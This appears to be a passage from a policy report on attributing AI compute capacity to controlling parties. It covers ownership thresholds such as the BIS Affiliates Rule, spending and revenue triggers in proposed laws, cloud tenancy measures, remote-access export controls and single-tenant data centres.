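The cut-off is a weakness of full attribution. Suppose it is 50% and Alpha sells 10.1% of Beta to a friendly investor, keeping 49.9%. Alpha's total immediately drops from 170,000 to 110,000, though Beta's managers may still do what Alpha asks. Under proportional attribution, the total falls only from 146,000 to about 140,000. If three investors each hold a third of Beta, none of them passes the cut-off, and the 60,000 chips appear only in Beta's own total. Only one shareholder can pass a cut-off of "more than 50%", but two equal partners both pass a cut-off of "50% or more", and the chips then count in full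 for each.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set an ownership threshold of "50% or more" in its Affiliates Rule of September 2025. American exporters need a licence to supply foreign parties on certain government lists, chiefly the Entity List. Before the rule, these restrictions did not cover a separate subsidiary unless it was listed itself. The rule extends them to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least half, directly or indirectly. Stakes held by different listed owners are added together. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of stakes of 30% and 20%, which together meet the threshold. Only ownership counts, so the rule does not automatically apply if a listed party appoints the board but owns only 45%, although exporters may still want to look more closely at the customer.

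The restrictions also pass down a chain of companies. Suppose a listed company owns half of X, and X owns half of Y. The restrictions cover X because of its owner, and Y because of X, even though the listed company's economic interest in Y is only a quarter (0.5 × 0.5). If Y had 60,000 H100-equivalents and a capacity limit worked the same way, all 60,000 would count toward the listed company's total, compared with 15,000 under proportional attribution.

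However, a capacity limit could not copy the rule completely. For an export licence, the exporter needs only a yes or no about the customer. If several listed parties own the customer, the strictest restrictions among them apply, even if the owner subject to those restrictions has a smaller stake, as Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) explains. Under a capacity limit, someone has to decide whose total the chips count towards. If one shareholder has 30% and another has 20%, it would be odd to attribute all the company's hardware to either of them, and attributing it to both would count it twice.

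The rule has been suspended for most of the time since it was issued. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year in November 2025, and it was due to return after 9 November 2026. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. National Law Review notes that this date matches an extension of the trade truce between the United States and China. The suspension is weak evidence about whether the ownership test works, because the two governments appear to have been bargaining over something else.

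### Measuring a company by what it spends

A regulator could also identify the most important AI companies by their budgets instead of their chips. The best-known argument for this is in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper that Dean Ball co-wrote before he joined the White House's science and technology office. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators should regulate large developers themselves, whatever models they are training.

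Ball and Ramakrishnan start with the problems of an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for a single model. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. At about that time OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Such a model does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, and the compute it uses to think doesn't count toward its training total. The smaller o1-mini could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. Other leading developers soon built reasoning models too.

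Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that legislators can define training compute well enough. A definition would have to settle whether repeated work counts twice when a run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved copy, and whether every use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after its release. It would also have to settle whether a model below the threshold is covered if its developer built it using a much more efficient design discovered by a model above the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that these questions can be answered, but they worry that different states will answer them differently, that developers will arrange their training to stay just under the threshold, and that regulators will then spend their time auditing training methods without improving safety.

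A threshold can also cover too many models. Sexton's memo for the think tank Third Way, *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026), reports that only a handful of models were believed to have passed 10^26 FLOP, but cites a projection of 239 by 2030. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of frontier companies to change much more slowly than the list of frontier models, so that a company-level trigger would need fewer updates and less technical knowledge to make them.

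They argue that rules about individual models would miss some of the risks a developer poses. For example, a developer might have a very capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Each could be acceptable alone, but the pair could be dangerous. A developer might also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each far below any threshold. It might let a foreign government steal an algorithmic secret, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. The same reasoning supports counting hardware by controller, since a party with several moderately sized clusters can combine their output in ways that inspecting one cluster would not reveal.

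Ball and Ramakrishnan offer an illustrative statute that covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It counts only spending on work intended to develop or train general-purpose models with abilities comparable to human cognition. They do not insist on the $1 billion figure, and they mention alternatives such as counting only spending on compute, or requiring both a spending test and a model test.

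A rough conversion shows how much hardware $1 billion represents. Take a rental price of $2 an hour for one H100 as an assumption:

$1 billion ÷ $2 = 500 million chip-hours

500 million ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 57,000 H100s running all year

At the same price, Alpha's 110,000 H100-equivalents cost it about $1.9 billion a year. If Alpha used all of them for research, it would be well over the trigger. If it used half of them to serve customers, its research computing would cost about $960 million, and its researchers' salaries would presumably bring the total above the trigger.

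A spending threshold also affects owners and tenants differently. A tenant pays every year, while a company that buys its chips may pay for most of them in one year and use them for several more. The sample text refers only to what a developer "has spent", so unless legislators said how to treat depreciation, the same hardware could put Alpha over the trigger every year and Beta over it only once.

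The sample text does not address affiliates. If Alpha spends $700 million on research and its affiliate Beta spends $400 million, neither is a covered developer on a literal reading, even though together they spend $1.1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate that developers might split their spending among several companies, but they argue that the law already has ways of dealing with this. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a company, which means disregarding its separate legal existence. Bankruptcy courts sometimes pool the assets and debts of related firms, labour law can treat nominally separate companies as one employer, and bank regulators have tests of common control. They add that an attempt at evasion would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

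That is persuasive for a developer that sets up three shell companies soon after the statute passes, but less so for Alpha and Beta, which may have been separate businesses for years. Veil piercing generally requires some abuse of the corporate form, and owning 60% of another company is not an abuse. The paper elsewhere discusses regulating "closely related groups of entities", so its authors would probably welcome an express clause that adds affiliates together. The clause would need only a sentence or two, and courts would not have to decide whether anyone acted in bad faith.

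### What a spending test misses

A year earlier, Heim and Koessler had made the case for training compute, and several of their reasons look stronger when compute is compared with spending. A developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Most importantly, a developer that uses less compute to stay under a threshold generally gets a weaker and probably less dangerous model, for a given design and training method. Under a spending test, it could move $200 million of salaries from "research" to "product engineering" without changing the model.

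This advantage is smaller than it was in 2024, because reasoning models have given developers another way to improve capability. Even then it was only partial. Toner and Fist, who organised workshops on frontier regulation for two Washington research centres, warned that strict duties above a compute threshold would encourage creative accounting. They compared this to American bank customers splitting large transactions to stay below the $10,000 at which banks must report them. But a budget is at least as easy to split as a training run.

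Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after the veto of SB 1047, objects more directly that the money spent on a model tracks its performance less closely than training compute does. The article is about the cost of individual models, not a company's annual budget, so it only partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan. To address the problem of o1, it suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for running the model. That would close some of the gap in coverage but add to the problems of definition that Ball and Ramakrishnan complain about.

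A small company that rents a lot of capacity for a short time is a harder case for a spending test. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 29 days, or about 70 million chip-hours, and would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A start-up could raise $300 million, rent 100,000 H100s for a month, complete a run as large as those California regulates, and still be $700 million short of the spending trigger. It may have difficulty finding a provider willing to rent out so many chips for so short a time. But California's threshold would apply to it from the beginning of the run, and a capacity limit based on the right to choose workloads would apply as soon as it rented slightly more than 100,000 H100s.

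Ball and Ramakrishnan hope to exempt small companies, which would spare start-ups the cost of compliance and let scarce regulators concentrate on a few firms. Heim and Koessler share this aim, and cite the rough correlation between compute and cost as an advantage of compute thresholds. They accept that falling prices will bring less wealthy developers over a fixed threshold, and treat this as one reason to raise it. The two pairs disagree about how to treat a company that is small in every respect except the size of its model.

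Ball and Ramakrishnan do concede a different gap, which is that dangerous abilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon. They think regulating the largest developers would then still be necessary but might no longer be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the rest, beyond investing heavily in defences. Counting hardware by controller would not help much either, since these models would need little hardware.

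### Company tests in state laws and a federal proposal

Legislators have mostly combined tests for models with tests for companies. California's SB 53 adds a company test to its training-run threshold and puts its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only on a "large frontier developer", defined as one whose gross revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois's SB 315 also has a $500 million revenue test, and New York's RAISE Act shares California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as Sexton notes.

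SB 53 has the affiliate clause that Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text lacks. It defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. The law uses full attribution with control as the cut-off, so if Alpha trained a covered model, all of Beta's revenue would count towards the $500 million, not just 60% of it. The revenue of a parent company that controlled Alpha, and of any other company the parent controlled, would also count.

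The act doesn't define control, which makes it both broader and vaguer than the export rule. A shareholder with 49.9% and the right to appoint most of the directors would very probably be an affiliate in California, but not under the 50% rule. However, somebody has to read the shareholders' agreement to apply the act, and may have to argue about it in court. That seems acceptable for an annual revenue test, which allows months to collect the figures. It would be a more serious drawback for a capacity limit, which a company could exceed on the day it signed a lease.

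Revenue is also an indirect measure of AI activity. A laboratory with a billion dollars of investment, 150,000 rented chips and no product on sale has no revenue, so it would escape the heavier duties even while training the largest model in the world. A supermarket chain whose subsidiary trained one model above the threshold would have to comply in full. The revenue test makes more sense as a measure of who can afford to comply, and on that view it is reasonable to include the supermarket chain.

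Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes a spending test instead. The federal blueprint in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover any company that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. Covered companies would face examinations of their safety practices as a whole and have to file quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research. This is close to a hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe as a sensible intermediate step, in which a company comes under the law because of a model but its duties extend to its other activities.

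ARI's spending threshold is a tenth of Ball and Ramakrishnan's, and both the laboratory with no revenue and the start-up with its single $140 million run would meet it. At that price, the spending test excludes hardly anyone who meets the compute threshold. It would exclude more companies if the price of an H100-hour fell below about $1.43, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would then cost less than $100 million, and a company that trained only one such model a year would no longer meet the test. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle, which might solve this if the regulator adjusted the spending threshold at the same time.

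ARI's definition of a covered developer doesn't mention affiliates. If Alpha and Beta trained a model jointly and each paid $70 million, it is unclear whether either would be covered. Because both conditions must hold, a company that used all its chips to serve other people's models would have no duties under the blueprint, however many chips it controlled.

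## Shared hardware: how a cluster's capacity is divided among its users

Alpha's share of Site A has so far been counted as the 30,000 H100-equivalents it reserves there. The cloud provider's records would also show the average and peak number of chips Alpha runs. These three figures can differ widely, so anyone writing a per-controller limit has to specify which one counts.

### Reserved, on-demand and spare chips

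Cloud providers rent out AI chips by the node, a single computer that usually holds several of them. Customers with steady needs reserve nodes and pay for them whether or not they use them, while those with irregular needs rent nodes on demand. Providers bill for reserved nodes in units of days to months and for on-demand nodes in units of seconds to hours, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what compute providers could do for regulators. Providers also sell spare capacity at a discount but can take it back at short notice.

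The same chip can therefore have several users in one day. On average, Alpha uses 18,000 of the 30,000 H100-equivalents it reserves at Site A. If the contract allows it, the provider can lend the other 12,000 to a university until Alpha wants them. At its busiest, Alpha uses 45,000 by adding to its full reservation 15,000 that it rents on demand when other tenants aren't using them.

Resellers make a provider's records harder to interpret. Suppose a company rents 10,000 H100-equivalents at Site A and sublets them to 200 start-ups. The provider sees one customer with 10,000. A rule that assigns capacity to whoever has the right to choose the workloads should divide the 10,000 among the start-ups, but only the reseller knows each one's share. If one developer secretly controlled all 200 start-ups, the provider would have no way of noticing.

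### Counting both the provider and the tenant

If a rule counted hardware for both landlord and tenant, the cloud provider's 200,000 H100-equivalents at Sites A and B would become 400,000.

A register can require both the user and the provider to report the same chips so that the regulator can compare their reports. If Alpha reports 30,000 chips at Site A and the provider reports leasing Alpha 45,000 there, the regulator knows to ask about the 15,000 difference.

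Under a cap, rented chips should count only toward the tenant's total. But the rule must also count the provider's own use, or Google could train models on its own hardware with no "customer" to report. Heim and colleagues likewise argue that an AI company should not be able to avoid their proposals by classifying its usage as internal.

Spare capacity can cause a second kind of double counting. If the rule measures Alpha by its reservation and the university by its actual use, the total for Site A comes to 42,000 chips, though the site has only 30,000. Using the same measure for every tenant prevents this.

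### What a provider can measure

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has consumed on a cluster. The easier of their two methods needs only the invoice, which shows how many chips the customer had and for how long. If Alpha has only its reserved chips at Site A for 30 days, the result at 40% utilisation is:

30,000 × (9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 2.59 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

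This is Alpha's compute budget for the month. Alpha might use it for one large model, several small ones or answering users' questions, so the budget is an upper limit for any single model. Even at 100% utilisation, it would be only 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Without knowing anything about Alpha's work, the provider could therefore assure a regulator that Alpha did not carry out an entire run of 10^26 FLOP at Site A that month. It could not rule out that Alpha did part of such a run there and the rest elsewhere.

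The other method uses measurements from the hardware. Counters on the chips record how many instructions the chips execute, and the provider can also measure data flowing through their memory and between nodes. Power consumption is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to performance. These measurements replace the assumed 40% with a figure for what the chips actually did, but a provider that collects them learns more about its customer's business.

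Providers already have much of this information. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and found that they often collect data on clusters and nodes to improve their services. The provider itself records which machines a customer rented and for how many hours, so the customer can hardly falsify that record, although it can give a false name or address.

Providers design their services so that they normally cannot see a customer's code or data, which means they can't tell which texts a model learned from or whether its developer ran a safety test. They can still make a good guess at the type of work from how it uses the chips and network. In 2024, training a frontier model typically meant running tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of data exchange between them and little internet traffic.

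Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that told apart ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, using records of over 3,000 jobs on a university system. They warn against expecting the same accuracy on a commercial cloud, because the classifiers' developers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and a real customer might disguise its work. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each false alarm means reporting a customer to the government. One possible solution is confidential computing, in which a secure area of the chip lets the customer prove one fact about a job while keeping the rest secret. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this for such purposes in commercial use.

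This uncertainty is a serious problem for checking a training-run threshold, because the checker has to know what the chips computed. It matters much less for a capacity limit. If Alpha may have no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, the provider only has to know how many Alpha has, not what Alpha does with them.

### Reserved, average or peak use

Suppose Alpha keeps all of Site B running, so that the site adds 80,000 on any measure. The choice of measure at Site A then decides whether Alpha is over the limit of 100,000:

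| Measure | Site A | Site B | Alpha's total | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 30,000 | 80,000 | 110,000 | Yes |
| Average use | 18,000 | 80,000 | 98,000 | No |
| Peak use | 45,000 | 80,000 | 125,000 | Yes |

Reserved capacity is the most convenient measure because both parties know it before they sign the contract. If the provider does not reserve the same chip for two customers, their reservations cannot add up to more than the site holds. But the measure excludes on-demand chips, so a developer that reserved nothing and rented 120,000 chips by the hour would have a total of zero.

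Average use is the best guide to how much computing Alpha does, but it leaves out the 12,000 idle chips that Alpha could start using immediately. A capacity limit is meant to cover what a party could do, including with idle chips. The average also depends heavily on the period it covers. If one tenant could take over all of Site A, it would complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 24 days at 40% utilisation, but that use averaged over a year would be only about 8,000 H100-equivalents.

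A peak measure would catch that tenant, but it would also catch companies that went over the limit for an hour. In one hour, Alpha's extra 15,000 chips perform about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.02% of a run of 10^26. Adding peaks together also exaggerates the total, because tenants are busy at different times. If every tenant at Site A peaked at one and a half times its reservation, as Alpha does, their peaks would add up to 180,000 chips on a site with 120,000.

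A sensible compromise might be to count each tenant's reservation or its highest average use over any week, whichever is larger. The tenant that took over Site A would count for 120,000. Even if Alpha had been using only 18,000, a single hour at 45,000 would raise its weekly average by less than 200, and its total would remain 110,000. Some chips would still count twice when a provider lent one tenant's idle reservation to another, but this would affect the outcome only for tenants already close to the limit. Providers that bill by the hour could calculate this figure from their invoices.

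### Tenants who use several providers

Alpha's total is easy to find because the same provider runs both of the sites it rents. If Site B belonged to a second provider, the first would see a customer with 30,000 H100-equivalents and the second a customer with 80,000, both under the limit. Someone would have to discover that the two customers are the same company and add the figures.

Banks must verify who their customers are, a practice known as "know your customer". *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan's 2023 submission to the Commerce Department, proposed similar checks for cloud customers whose use of advanced chips exceeds a high threshold. Heim and colleagues add that there are few enough of these customers for providers to use the more thorough checks banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning a report on who ultimately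 owns the company.

Identifying customers isn't enough to total their compute use across providers, so Heim and Egan also want providers to share information about customers who are approaching the threshold. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. They also propose that providers report regional figures on smaller users to the government rather than to each other, which could reduce antitrust concerns.

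Reporting to the government also looks like the better choice for a capacity limit. Alpha's 30,000 H100-equivalents at the first provider are far below the 100,000 limit, so a search confined to customers close to the limit would miss Alpha. If every provider had to report each customer with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, a developer could go unreported only by staying below 10,000 at every provider, and it would need at least 11 providers to exceed the limit. At Site A, providers would have to report Alpha and at most eight of the other 39 tenants, since those 39 share 90,000 H100-equivalents.

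A developer might still rent through several companies or move from one provider to the next. Heim and colleagues describe a customer that starts training a model at one provider and continues at another, so that neither sees a run above the training threshold. They therefore want providers to estimate a customer's rate of computing as well as the total. A customer that uses 60,000 chips for two weeks at each of three providers has a small total at each, but anyone can tell from the number of chips that it is a large developer.

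Developers have good reason to dislike reporting of their rented capacity. Rivals could infer from a sudden rise in a laboratory's rented capacity that it is about to train a new model, and some of the companies that rent out capacity are themselves rivals. Google, for example, supplies capacity to Anthropic and competes with it. A government database of every large tenant would also interest foreign intelligence services. One-way reporting addresses the risk from rivals but not the risk from foreign intelligence services.

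The direct cost is probably modest, since providers already keep the billing records and would report on few customers. Heim and colleagues also expect limited effects on competition, because their measures would apply only to workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They worry more about providers with close financial ties to a developer, as Microsoft has with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. Both partners gain from faster progress, so they have an unusually strong motive to agree on a false report. Heim and Egan also see a risk that customers will move to providers in countries without such rules.

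These burdens seem acceptable for tenants with thousands of chips. They would be much harder to justify if the limit were as low as the 16 H100-equivalents in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because providers would have to investigate many small businesses and university departments.

### American rules on who rents the chips

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed the rules on foreign cloud customers that Executive Order 14110 had called for. They would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes to verify every foreign customer and its ultimate owners. Heim and colleagues note that critics called this broad requirement ineffective against cyberattacks, bad for privacy and harmful to American companies abroad. The rules also left out domestic customers, so a regulator couldn't have used them to calculate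 a total for an American Alpha. The department had not finished the rules when President Trump revoked the order, and it does not appear to have done so since.

Most of the activity since then has been in export controls, where the argument has been over the meaning of the word "for". An October 2023 rule barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia is "for" a Chinese company that rents it. For three years, the industry mostly treated this question of attribution as if the answer were no. Chinese companies rented chips, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

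The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance several times without resolving this. When it announced the end of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) repeated that chips "for" companies with a Chinese parent need a licence, but did not require genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations to stop ongoing activity.

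The remote-access rule of November 2026 made it explicit that renting more than about 758 H100s to covered customers requires a licence. BIS also maintains that the 2023 wording already covered rented chips, which the National Law Review expects to surprise many companies. Data centres that already serve covered customers above the limit have 90 days, until the middle of February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Ignorance is a poor defence, because a supplier "knows" about a use if it is aware of a high probability of it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

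A separate rule from January 2026 allows exports to China of chips such as NVIDIA's H200 case by case. The buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users that are in one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or have a parent company there (Federal Register, 2026). For a Chinese cloud company, the list could include most of its customers.

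*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, judges these conditions almost entirely unenforceable. They depend on companies such as Alibaba reporting on their customers to a foreign government, while Chinese law obliges these companies to help their own country's military and security services. This strong objection applies to any scheme that relies on providers. Their records are useful only if they have more to fear from the regulator than from their customers or their own government.

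NVIDIA told buyers that it would stop selling to any company that rents more than half of its chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The rule limits the share of chips rented to Chinese companies, not the number. A buyer with 100,000 H100s that rented 40,000 to one Chinese developer would pass NVIDIA's test with more than 50 times the capacity at which BIS requires a licence.

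Congress has not settled whether BIS has the power to regulate renting. The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau this power, and the House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The Senate had not passed it as of November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had itself supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed a new statute. A company that challenges the November rule in court will probably cite that support against the bureau.

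The White House added similar language on overseas data centres to another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but this one had not yet become law.

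A milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports might expose a suspicious customer, but they would be no use for adding up what each customer rents, because a customer's total would be wrong if even one of its providers did not report.

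### Renting chips and buying access to a model

A company that rents chips loads its own software on them and decides what they compute. A company that buys access to a finished model sends it questions, and the seller decides which chips produce the answers. If Alpha used Site B to answer questions from ten million people, all 80,000 H100-equivalents would still be Alpha's. A service between these two lets the customer train or adapt a model with the provider's software, without handling the machines directly.

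| What the customer buys | Usual name | Who controls the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the machines | Infrastructure as a service | The customer |
| Tools that train or run the customer's model | Platform as a service | Mostly the customer, though the provider assigns the chips |
| Answers from a finished model | Software as a service | The seller of the model, or whoever runs it |

Buying answers can nevertheless replace much of a developer's own computing. A developer might buy millions of answers from a stronger model and train its own model on them. It controls none of the seller's chips, so its capacity total stays the same. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count the purchased computing towards the new model's training total. They admit that the buyer often can't know how much computing its questions used, and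 would accept an estimate based on market prices. At the earlier assumptions of $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, so a developer that spent that sum on answers would have bought at most roughly 10^25 FLOP, and less if the seller made a profit.

Casper and colleagues also recommend a separate threshold for cost, since an invoice shows exactly what the buyer paid. Counting the same chips toward the seller's capacity and their output toward the buyer's training total is not double counting, because capacity is a rate and the training total is an amount of work.

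The US Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act covers only infrastructure services, while the House's version seems broad enough to include access to finished models, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS thinks the Senate text is too narrow, because a Chinese company that could no longer rent bare machines could train the same model on a managed platform. It recommends adding platform services but is more cautious about finished models, since including them would in effect let BIS decide who may use American AI.

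The government has already tried to control access to particular models. IAPS describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on controls meant for military intelligence, and it was unclear whether a foreigner who only typed questions into a model was receiving an export. Anthropic shut off access to the models, presumably because it thought such use counted as an export.

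The November rule also extends beyond renting. According to Jones Day, it requires a licence when somebody uses remote access to train or supply models for covered companies. A Chinese company that only buys a model's answers might therefore bring a data centre under the rule, even if it doesn't choose what any chip there does. That is reasonable for an export control, which is meant to deny certain companies the benefit of the chips. But a capacity limit that worked this way would attribute Alpha's servers to the millions of people who use its chatbot, even though none of them could train a model on those servers.

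## Single-tenant hardware: whether it should get relief

Alpha rents all of Site B, so the cloud provider doesn't have to divide capacity there among customers. A drafter might want lighter rules for this simpler case, ranging from less paperwork to leaving the site out of Alpha's total.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposals offered no relief for single-tenant hardware. Its planned identity checks for foreign cloud customers covered "dedicated" services, in which one customer gets a whole physical machine, as well as services that split a machine among several customers. The definition appears in Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements for IaaS Providers*. The department's test for a large cluster, which Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* quotes, did not depend on the number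 of tenants. The training-run thresholds in the EU and California don't depend on tenancy either, because they count operations per model. Since none of these rules contains a single-tenant exemption, the arguments about one concern how a rule should be designed.

### Who can see the workload and who can stop it

One kind of single-tenant hardware is a data centre that a developer owns and runs itself, as Meta does at its Prometheus site. Meta can see and stop anything that runs there, and no outside company can do either. An electricity company could in principle cut the supply, but some of the largest sites, including Abilene, have their own power plants. Heim and colleagues would give such a developer the same duties as any other provider, including refusing service to customers who break the rules, so Meta would have to refuse service to itself if it broke them.

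A developer may instead lease a whole site. At New Carlisle, Indiana, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic is the only user, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Anthropic knows what it is running, while Amazon can measure how heavily the hardware is working and can presumably also stop it. Heim and Egan point out that a provider can restrict or shut off rented computing at any stage, whereas a company that has sold its chips no longer controls them. At Abilene, different companies may hold these powers, because Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* treats Oracle as the owner of the chips but not the operator of the facility.

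A tenant can also rent dedicated servers inside a shared site. When several customers share one machine, the provider normally runs software that separates them and lets it see some of their activity. A customer with a machine to itself can often install its own operating system, and the provider then loses that visibility. The provider still knows which machines it has rented out and can disconnect one customer's servers without affecting other customers.

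Government installations are the hardest for a regulator to see into. If a defence ministry runs its own cluster, its staff can watch and stop the work, but secrecy laws may keep a civilian regulator out. "Sovereign" sites, which a country sponsors to have computing on its own territory, may still have a foreign tenant. Epoch AI's table of large sites lists G42, an Emirati company, as the owner of Stargate UAE and OpenAI as the user, with a projected 2 million H100-equivalents there by 2028. The American government could order OpenAI to stop a training run at the site, but it would need the Emirati government's help to switch off the chips.

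### Who occupies the largest data centres

If the largest clusters mostly serve one tenant, then relief for single-tenant hardware would go mainly to the hardware that a capacity limit is meant to cover. In the latest ranking by Epoch AI, which converts chips at their 8-bit speeds, these are the five largest AI data centres by computing capacity:

| Site | H100-equivalents | Owner of the chips | Users |
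|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Prometheus | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft |

Three of the five have a single user, and together they hold about 54% of the capacity in the table. The largest clusters are therefore commonly dedicated, but the largest site is shared.

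Sharing a site this large with two other users is very different from sharing Site A with 39 other tenants. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) built Colossus 2 in stages, starting with a cluster of about 110,000 chips and then adding a second of the same size, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. It is not clear how the three users divide the site. If each has its own cluster, the site is shared but every cluster is single-tenant. A rule on single tenancy therefore has to specify whether it applies to servers, clusters or whole sites.

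Fairwater Atlanta raises a different problem, which is how to define tenancy. The company QTS built it with Microsoft as the tenant, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. The building has one tenant, but its chips probably have two users. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI would be one of the site's biggest customers, so there may be more. Fairwater would count as dedicated if a rule defined tenancy by the building's lease, but not if it defined tenancy by who uses the chips.

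A site with one tenant also isn't necessarily training one enormous model. Anthropic took over Colossus 1 mainly to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, which suggests that the site's mix of chip types made it poorly suited to training SpaceX's own models. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* likewise cautions that a data centre can run many workloads at once. The table is good evidence of who commands the most capacity, but weaker evidence of where the largest training runs happen.

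Outsiders sometimes can't tell who the tenant is. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* lists Anthropic as the only user of a site in Mississippi, but marks this as speculative. For Lake Mariner, in New York State, Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* lists AI XPV Platform as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as the likely user, but its table of large sites lists Fluidstack as the owner and adds G42 as a user. A regulator would have to see the contracts before granting relief to either site.

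### What single tenancy makes easier

Dedicated hardware does save work. All of Site B's capacity goes to Alpha, so nobody has to reconcile reservations with actual use or trace spare chips on loan to a university. Dedicated hardware may also allow less duplicate reporting. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* says the September 2024 proposal covered both developers and their cloud providers. Under a rule like that, the second report on Site B would usually add little.

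If something goes wrong, the regulator also has only one company to ask about the workload, but that company may not be responsible for everything else. If Anthropic is the only user at Lake Mariner, it can explain what was running there, but another company owns the chips and Fluidstack leases the buildings. To find out who could enter the server halls or turn off the power, a regulator might have to ask all three. One company is responsible for everything only where a developer owns and runs its own site, as Meta does.

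Single tenancy improves security because no other customer can reach the tenant's data through a shared machine. This matters most for a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, since anyone who copies them can run the model. But reserving the hardware doesn't stop thieves who break in from outside or who work for the developer or the provider. Heim and colleagues note that AI companies using the same provider all benefit from its spending on physical and digital security. A developer that moved to its own site to avoid other tenants would have to pay for that protection itself.

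These are reasons for shorter forms, and perhaps for a lighter check on how well a site separates its customers, but none of them changes how large a model the hardware could train.

### Why dedicated capacity matters more to a limit

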